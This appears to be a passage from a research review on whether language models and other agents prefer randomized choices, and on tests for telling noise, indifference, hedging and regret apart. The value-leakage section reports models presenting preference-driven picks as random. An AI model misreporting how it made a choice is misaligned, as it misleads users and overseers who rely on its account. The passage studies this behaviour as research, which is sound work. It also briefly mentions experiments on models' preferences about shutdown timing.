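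A model that answers "depends" may have incomplete preferences, or the question may only lack detail. Models are also poor at recognizing incomplete preferences described in a prompt. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with lists of preferences that did not settle which of two bundles was better. Two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they answered every matching question that had a definite answer. How often a model declines to choose therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of question.

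Tak and colleagues also tested for ambiguity aversion. In their example, one urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, another held 50 balls in unknown proportions, and drawing red from the chosen urn won $30. Most models picked the known urn nearly every time. Ambiguity aversion would explain this, but so would expecting fewer red balls in the unknown urn, which the experiment could not rule out because it offered no bet on black. One version of Olmo 3 seemed indifferent to the unknown odds, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options. The models could not toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, so the experiment did not test whether they would do so as a hedge.

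### Randomizing on request

A model with a reason to randomize may still be unable to do it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to flip a coin in each of 200 separate calls, and it answered heads 85 percent of the time. When they asked for A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent, it answered A all 200 times, though it gave the correct percentages when asked to describe the distribution.

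Raising the temperature is not a practical solution. For some of the requested distributions, the top two answers' scores were so far apart that a 70–30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, and the highest setting available was 2. Training seems to make the problem worse. In one family of open models, Jang and colleagues found that on average 24 percent of the probability was in the wrong place before the model was trained to follow instructions. That rose to 32, 41 and then 44 percent over three further stages of training.

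In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) found that eight models asked to answer randomly with given probabilities almost always gave the more likely answer. If the prompt asked for "1" with 49 percent probability, they nearly always answered "0". *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), a benchmark of 11 models on 15 distributions, also describes models as struggling with this kind of task.

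Newer models have the same difficulty. Foster asked six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, to match nine different target probabilities. A model that always picked the likelier option, and split evenly when the target was one half, would miss the targets by 15.4 percentage points on average. The models that reasoned first missed by 15.5 to 18.7 points. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 points.

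Some models came closer to the targets when they could see their earlier answers, but they did this by keeping count. With a target of one half, Gemma 4 chose each option exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-answer sequences. Fair coin flips would split evenly in about 12 of them. With a target of one third, it chose the option exactly three times in 44 sequences. This suggests that Gemma was trying to produce the requested proportions and could not do so in a single answer.

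These failures make a model's choice frequencies poor evidence against a preference for randomization. Suppose a model's best option is a 70–30 mixture of A and B, but it must give a single answer. If it always answers A, it looks like an agent that prefers A.

Giving models a source of random numbers mostly solves the problem. When Foster's models could call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, their average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what perfect randomization would produce by chance.

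But a model can also misuse a random number. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them in separate conversations to pick randomly between two of them for a group of friends. Without tools, GPT-5.5's ratings had a 0.82 correlation with how often it picked each activity. With a clock that showed the time to a millionth of a second, the correlation was still 0.53, partly because the model often decided how to interpret the digits after seeing them. It fell to 0.14 with a coin-flip tool, where heads naturally means the first option.

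The models usually presented these choices as random. The ratings might reflect what a model thinks is good for the friends rather than what it likes, and Betley and colleagues could not fully separate the two. Either way, a model's statement that it chose randomly is weak evidence that it did. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) similarly found that most models kept strong preferences in tests of social bias even when told to answer randomly. However, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no significant bias in the activities test at the highest reasoning setting.

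### Mixing in games

Under standard theory, the model in Foster's matching game should choose Top half the time, however large its prize for playing Top against Left. Those odds give the opponent the same expected payoff from Left and Right, so the opponent cannot profit from predicting the model. But with an $800 prize, each of the six models chose Top in at least 95 percent of its replies when it reasoned first. In an earlier experiment, people chose Top 96 percent of the time.

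Many of the models worked out the theoretical solution and then didn't follow it. In one reply, a Gemma model wrote that it should be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top. This is not necessarily a mistake, because, as in rock-paper-scissors, a fixed choice does no worse than randomizing against an opponent who follows the theory.

Yang and Zhang found the same gap between reasoning and action in a task without an opponent. They asked five models to assign a piece of genetic sequence that matched genes A and B equally well, when 1,000 other pieces had matched only A and 1,500 only B. To keep the totals accurate over many such pieces, a model should choose A 40 percent of the time. All five models worked this out but almost always chose B.

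Foster also offered the models the random-number tool during the game, without telling them to use it. This is close to offering them a free coin flip. When the prize for Top against Left was $200, Top and Bottom were equally good against an opponent who played each side half the time. Gemma used the tool in 98 percent of these decisions, but in only 7 percent when the prize was $400 or more. (These figures include decisions in both players' roles and with other base prizes.) Qwen's use fell from 96 to 62 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash used the tool every time at the lowest prize and 38 percent of the time at the highest.

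We would expect this pattern from models that randomize when indifferent and stop when one option looks better. Haiku, Luna and Nemotron kept using the tool in at least 85 percent of decisions at the higher prizes, and may simply have been following the theory. Prompting also matters. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that in a tournament that supplied random numbers, stronger models tended to follow the numbers when the prompt hinted at it, while weaker models remained predictable.

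Foster's tool was free, so a model's use of it does not show that the model strictly prefers to randomize. Charging a fee for the tool would be more informative, as would offering a choice between gambles with no opponent to outwit. A search found no experiments that charge ordinary language models for a coin flip, or that slightly improve one option to see whether they keep randomizing.

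## Tests for reading an objective from random behaviour

Suppose an agent always faces the same two options, and picks A 88 percent of the time and B 12 percent. Under the logit rule, these shares depend only on the ratio of the gap between the options' values to the temperature, and here that ratio is about 2. An agent with a gap of 0.2 and a temperature of 0.1 would choose this way, and so would an agent with a gap of 20 and a temperature of 10. Their choices look the same, even though the second agent loses a hundred times as much, by its own values, each time it picks B.

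The agent may also prefer the mixture. The hedging agent, for example, values a lottery at the lower of its two expected scores. If A scores 6 and 3 while B scores 0 and 22, the agent's best mixture has an 88 percent chance of A and is worth 5.28, compared with 3 for A alone. An entropy bonus can produce the same shares, and so can a KL penalty towards a reference policy that already had them. Watching the agent for longer would measure the 88 percent more precisely but would not show which of these produced it.

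Helzner describes part of this identification problem mathematically. Multiplying every utility by 10 and dividing the agent's sensitivity to utility by 10 leaves its choice probabilities unchanged. Helzner fixes the scale by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, but estimates can then be compared only between experiments that use the same outcomes. In the investment choices that Buchanan and Foster studied, an extra unit of utility raised an option's score by 1.48 in Gemma 4 and by 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B. From these choices, we can't tell whether Gemma cares more about returns or Llama chooses more noisily.

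Researchers can avoid estimating utilities by listing the options an agent finds acceptable, but they then need a cut-off. Ok and Tserenjigmid count an option as acceptable if the agent picks it at least a set fraction as often as its most popular option. Here the agent picks B 14 percent as often as A, so B is acceptable with a cut-off of 10 percent but not 20 percent. They check every cut-off instead of justifying a single one.

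### How noise can imitate a violation of expected utility

To tell the explanations apart, testers have to change the choice and see how the agent responds. But noise can make an agent respond in ways that seem to violate expected utility. In an example from Echenique and Tserenjigmid, an agent chooses between a certain $10, with a utility of 8, and a 90 percent chance of $30, with an expected utility of 10.8. Noise changes the value of each option by up to 1, which is too little to close the gap of 2.8, so the agent always takes the gamble.

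If both chances of winning are divided by four, the expected utilities become 2 and 2.7, and the agent picks the $10 lottery 21 percent of the time. The independence axiom requires the agent's preference to be the same in both questions. The agent's utilities have not changed, but a tester who compared only the choice rates, 0 percent and 21 percent, would report a violation.

The same effect can produce the usual Allais pattern. If the certain payment is slightly better than the gamble, it gets most of the choices at first and a smaller majority after the chances shrink. Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore recommend counting a violation only if the majority changes sides, because in most models noise pulls the shares towards one half but not past it. They apply both standards to 143 earlier experiments. The safer option became less popular in 79 percent, but the majority switched from the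 safer to the riskier option in only 41 percent. In another 7 percent, it switched the other way.

The stricter standard can miss real violations. For one simulated agent with a non-expected-utility objective, only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities changed which option it preferred. Testers therefore need options close in value. The standard can also fail if errors systematically favour one option.

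We can use the same standard to test for a preference for randomization by offering the agent a choice between a mixture of A and B and A alone, then between the mixture and B alone. If noise affects each option separately, the mixture's underlying value is no higher than the better option's, so the agent should not choose the mixture over that option more than half the time. If the utility function itself varies between choices, as in random expected utility, the agent prefers the mixture to A exactly when it prefers B to A, and prefers the mixture to B exactly when it prefers A to B. Its rates of choosing the mixture in the two comparisons therefore add up to 100 percent, apart from ties. Under either kind of noise, an expected-utility agent cannot choose the mixture more than half the time in both comparisons.

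### Varying order, labels and temperature

Before testing for a preference, researchers should find out how much of the randomness comes from how the options are presented. They can put each option in every position and under every label, start a new conversation for each choice, and compare results across versions before pooling them. Foster used 12 versions of each question. When three models answered immediately, their choices differed between versions by more than chance in 35 of 36 conditions.

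A strong position effect does not rule out indifference, because an indifferent agent may break ties by taking the first option. Buchanan and Foster measured this by offering models a choice between an investment and an identical copy. Several models, including Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, put nearly all the probability on one label. Seemingly neutral labels may also bias the choice. Yang and Zhang found that all but one of their models favoured "1" over "0".

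The randomness of a model's choices can also depend on language. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models simulated a coin toss almost evenly in one language but mostly gave one answer in another. But Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked outcomes similarly in seven languages. A model's ranking of options can therefore be more stable across languages than the randomness of its choices, so testers should check both.

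Changing the sampling temperature helps locate the source of the randomness. If a model answers with a single token, halving the temperature should raise an option's share from 88 percent to 98 percent, and doubling it should lower the share to 73 percent. An agent that follows a random-number tool should not show this pattern. But reasoning before the answer can also break the pattern, so its absence is weak evidence of deliberate randomization. Even a perfect fit would not explain why training gave the options those probabilities.

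An experiment that finds no effect of temperature may be too small to detect one. Helzner collected 300 choices from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at each of five temperatures on a task about insurance claims, and found no clear trend. He calculates that the experiment could reliably detect only a change large enough to roughly halve the model's sensitivity to expected utility.

### Offering a mixture, free and at a price

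Next, testers can offer a device that picks A with 88 percent probability and B otherwise, ideally as an alternative to only one option at a time. If A, B and the device are all available, a hedging agent that can randomize by itself has no reason to give up points for the device. If only A and the device are available, the agent cannot make the mixture by itself, so the hedging agent with scores of 6 and 3 for A would give up as much as 2.28 points on each score to use the device.

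A softmax agent with rewards of 1 for A and 0.8 for B and a temperature of 0.1 picks the free device over A 44 percent of the time and over B 85 percent of the time. The second figure alone might look like a preference for randomizing. An indifferent agent may accept the device for free but should refuse to pay any fee. An agent with incomplete preferences may pay, so payment alone does not show that it prefers the mixture.

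The agent also has to care about the price. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) used coins to test how strongly models preferred some content to other content. The paper acknowledges that some models may have just picked whatever paid more coins, though it says the differences between models make this less of a concern. A model that treats coins as its goal would refuse every fee, which would hide any preference for mixing. A model that ignores hypothetical money might pay for anything. Testers can check for this by offering a choice between A at its normal price and the same A with a pointless fee.

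Foster's random-number tool applies this test to language models without charging them, though in a game with an opponent. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, even strong models sometimes fell back on fixed rules when the prompt framed the game differently, so testers should vary the wording of the offer. Charging for the device is a proposal borrowed from human experiments. The shutdown experiments did charge language models, but for different odds of early and late shutdown, not for a coin toss.

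### Giving the agent its own mixture back

Testers can let an agent choose the probabilities of A and B, then let it choose the probabilities of A and the resulting mixture, M, as Adeney did with people. Suppose the agent first chooses 88 percent A and 12 percent B. If it is hedging, it should then choose M with 100 percent probability.

The two main noise models make different predictions. If noise affects each option separately, the softmax agent should pick A over M only 56 percent of the time, because M is much closer in value to A than B is. Under random expected utility, it should still pick A 88 percent of the time, because any utility function that ranks A above B also ranks A above M.

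A minimax-regret agent that treats M as an ordinary option will mix A and M in the same 88-to-12 proportion, because replacing B with M reduces the possible regret on both sides by the same factor. This test alone therefore cannot distinguish such an agent from one with random expected utility.

The procedure is another proposal borrowed from human studies. Language models are poor at randomizing on request, so testers need a device to carry out the chosen probabilities. They should also describe M both as a chance of getting A or B and as a single list of outcomes, in case the agent responds to how complicated M looks.

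### Sweetening one option

In the sweetening test, the agent chooses between A and B+, a slightly improved B. An indifferent agent should always take B+, while one with incomplete preferences may still choose either. The hedging agent keeps randomizing. If both of B's scores rise by one point, for example, its best mixture still gives A an 88 percent chance.

A noisy agent's response can be too small to see. If B's reward rises from 0.8 to 0.82, the softmax agent picks A 86 percent of the time instead of 88, and testers would need about 3,500 choices in each condition to detect this reliably. They can learn more by trying several sizes of improvement. Under the logit rule, the shares change smoothly, while an indifferent agent switches to B+ at the smallest improvement. An agent with incomplete preferences may keep choosing both options until B+ is good enough to beat A in every respect.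 Large random errors can blur these patterns.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forced choices make options look ranked even when a person cannot compare them. It describes how the person first rules out the worse options, then chooses among the rest by some other criterion, often partly random. Testers can offer "either" as a third answer and settle it with a random draw, much as Gerasimou did with gift cards. They still need B+ to find out whether an agent that picks "either" is indifferent.

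In the shutdown experiments, trained language models kept choosing randomly on questions with various scores, which comes close to a sweetening test. For ordinary language models, sweetening is still a proposal borrowed from research on human choice.

### Adding or duplicating an option

Testers can also measure how often an agent picks A when the only other option is B, then add a third option, C, and measure again. If A's probability rises, the agent violates regularity. A hedging agent can do this, but an agent with random utility cannot. A change in the odds of A over B does not by itself rule out random utility. It violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, a stricter condition that the logit rule requires but many random utility models do not satisfy.

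The evidence from AI models mostly concerns the stricter condition. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. They made nearly 300,000 calls on tasks such as classifying questions from bank customers. Adding even an unrelated label that received at most 0.1 percent of the probability typically changed the odds between the correct label and its main rival by about a quarter. With 255 labels, the odds typically changed by a factor of nearly three.

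These changes are evidence against fixed scores for each option, but they don't suggest hedging. An extra option changes the whole prompt and may affect how a model reads the others. Rajput and colleagues put the added label in every position, and repeated each condition to measure Jev's ordinary variation. A regularity test would need the same precautions. A test for hedging should compare adding an irrelevant C with adding a C that does well where A does badly. Only the second C should make a hedging agent pick A more often.

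Duplicating the option that leads to the worse outcome can make an agent with an entropy bonus choose that outcome more often, as the duplicated button example showed, while hedging gives no reason to do so. Independent noise has the same effect because the worse outcome gets two chances to score highest, but noise that affects both copies equally does not.

Rajput and colleagues gave Jev a paraphrase of the main wrong label. These are the average probabilities for questions where the correct answer was in real doubt:

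| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 0.656 | 0.344 | — |
| After adding it | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |
| Prediction with fixed scores | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Prediction if the copies count as one label | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |

Jev came close to treating the two wrong labels as one, although it favoured the original wording. Neither existing label became more likely on average, so the averages satisfy regularity even though the odds between them changed. A smaller model that scored each label separately came much closer to what fixed scores would predict. A system's response to a duplicate can therefore depend on how it computes its scores, without revealing a preference for entropy. These were classification tasks with right answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about preferences.

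Testers must decide whether to retrain a reinforcement-learning agent after adding the new button. If they don't, they learn how the existing policy generalizes to a button it has never seen. Retraining instead shows what the training objective rewards, which may not be what the original agent is trying to achieve.

### Revealing the outcome of the rejected option

To test for regret, testers can tell the agent, before it chooses, whether it will later learn what the other option would have paid. The payments and probabilities should be the same in both conditions. If the agent randomizes to avoid finding out that it chose wrongly, its choices should change when the other option's result will stay hidden. Under the other explanations, its choices should stay the same.

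This test is also a proposal borrowed from theories of human choice. It can miss an agent that calculates minimax regret, because that agent compares possible payments whether or not it will see them. Adding an option that the agent never picks is a better test for that kind of regret. If the conversation ends as soon as a language model chooses, hiding the result may also make no difference to its choice, so the model should receive the result and continue with another task.

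Exploration could produce a misleading positive result. If an agent will face the same options again, seeing what B would have yielded saves it from having to try B. Testers can prevent this by telling the agent that it will not face these options again.

### Comparing separate runs with choices in one context

An agent that chooses randomly in separate runs may follow a pattern when it can see its earlier choices. Testers can compare ten separate conversations with ten decisions in one conversation, recording how often the agent picks each option and how often it switches. An agent that picks A with probability p, independently each time, switches between consecutive choices with probability 2p(1−p), which is 21 percent for an 88-to-12 split and 50 percent for an even one.

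Foster ran this comparison on six language models asked to choose each option with a stated probability. When the target was one half and the models had access to their earlier answers, five of them picked one option 49 to 55 percent of the time overall. But those five switched between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 percent of the time, far more often than if their choices were independent. The sixth, Nemotron, switched only 41 percent of the time and picked one option 65 percent of the time.

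We would expect an agent that wants certain proportions and can remember its choices to alternate. Ordinary noise does not produce alternation. But Foster's models had instructions to mix, so their alternation does not show that they wanted a mixture. A model might also alternate because it has learned that random sequences look that way, or it might repeat itself to seem consistent.

Testers also need to tell the agent how its choices will count, because an EU agent has good reason to vary its answers if every choice counts, or if one success in several attempts is enough. To check whether the agent treats its attempts as a group, testers can repeat the original question and say that only this attempt will count.

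### The predictions together

The table assumes that order and labels do not explain the choices. "Noise" means random utility, and "entropy-seeking" means a softmax policy making a single choice.

| Test | Noise | Indifference | Entropy-seeking | Hedging | Regret | Incompleteness | Several attempts scored together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a mixture against A, then against B | Not usually chosen over both | May accept it, but pays no fee | Not usually chosen over both | Chosen over both, even for a small fee | Chosen over both if a device reduces blame | May accept it and may pay | Chosen over both, even for a small fee |
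| Offer the agent's own mixture against its favoured part | Favours the part | Either | Favours the part | Keeps the mixture | May mix again | Either | Keeps the mixture |
| Improve B slightly | Slightly more B | Always B | Slightly more B | Keeps mixing | Keeps mixing | May choose either | Keeps mixing |
| Add an option | No old option gains | No firm prediction | Every old option loses | An old option can gain | An old option can gain | No firm prediction | An old option can gain |
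| Duplicate B | More B in total if each copy has its own noise | No firm prediction | More B in total | No change | No change | No firm prediction | No change |
| Reveal the rejected outcome | No change | No change | No change | No change | Mixing can change | No change | No change |
| Repeat the choice in one context | Independent choices | No firm prediction | Independent choices | May alternate | May alternate | No firm prediction | Tries different options |

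### An invented agent

In this invented example, an agent orders spare parts from one of two suppliers. Supplier A has the part 60 percent of the time, and supplier B has it the other 40 percent. The testers know these odds but not how the developers trained the agent. In 400 separate runs, the agent orders from A 240 times, or 60 percent.

The testers first work out how many choices they need. To tell a true share of 60 percent from 50 percent, with an 80 percent chance of success and the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, they need

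n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / 0.1² ≈ 194 choices.

Comparing two conditions takes more choices, because both shares are uncertain. Telling 60 percent in one condition from 50 percent in another takes about 388 choices in each. The mixture test also needs more than 194 choices, because the agent has to favour the mixture in two separate comparisons, and an 80 percent chance of detecting both majorities takes about 254 choices in each. The testers decide on 400 for comparisons between conditions and 260 for each mixture test. They spread these over many wordings, since they would mainly learn about one prompt from hundreds of answers to it.

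The order of the suppliers makes little difference. The agent picks A 61 percent of the time when A is listed first and 59 percent when it is listed second. If the choice came from sampling a single token, halving the temperature should raise A's share to 69 percent. The share stays at 60 percent because, as the logs show, the agent usually calls a random-number tool.

The testers then offer a device that picks A with 60 percent probability and B otherwise. The agent chooses the device over A in 177 of 260 runs (68 percent) and over B in 226 (87 percent). When the device carries a small fee, the agent still chooses it in 64 and 83 percent of runs. An agent that maximized expected utility over single orders, with some noise, should not choose the device most of the time in both comparisons. When the agent sets the odds itself, it again chooses 60 percent A, and it usually keeps that mixture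 when the testers offer a choice between the mixture and A. This counts against the minimax form of regret.

Four more tests narrow down the explanation:

| Change | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| B offers a slightly lower price | Picks A 58% of the time | 0% if the agent had been indifferent |
| The menu lists B twice | Picks A 59% of the time | 43% under a softmax with fixed scores |
| The agent will learn whether the other supplier had the part | Picks A 61% of the time | 60% when it will not learn this |
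| The agent sees its earlier orders | Switches suppliers 91% of the time | 48% for independent choices |

With 400 choices in each condition, chance can easily produce differences of up to about 7 percentage points, so the testers cannot rule out small effects of the lower price or of learning the result. But the agent's choices clearly differ by a large margin from the predictions of indifference and softmax choice. Hedging now looks likely, and the agent seems to have a non-expected-utility objective.

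Finally, the testers state that only the current order will count. The agent now picks A in 388 of 400 runs, or 97 percent. Its developers had trained it on pairs of independent runs and counted a pair as a success if either run found the part. As in the earlier example of two attempts, a 60-to-40 mixture is the best policy under that rule, so the agent was maximizing expected utility over pairs of runs. If it had kept mixing after the last instruction, the testers could not have concluded that it was hedging, because a policy trained on pairs might keep mixing even when only one run counts.
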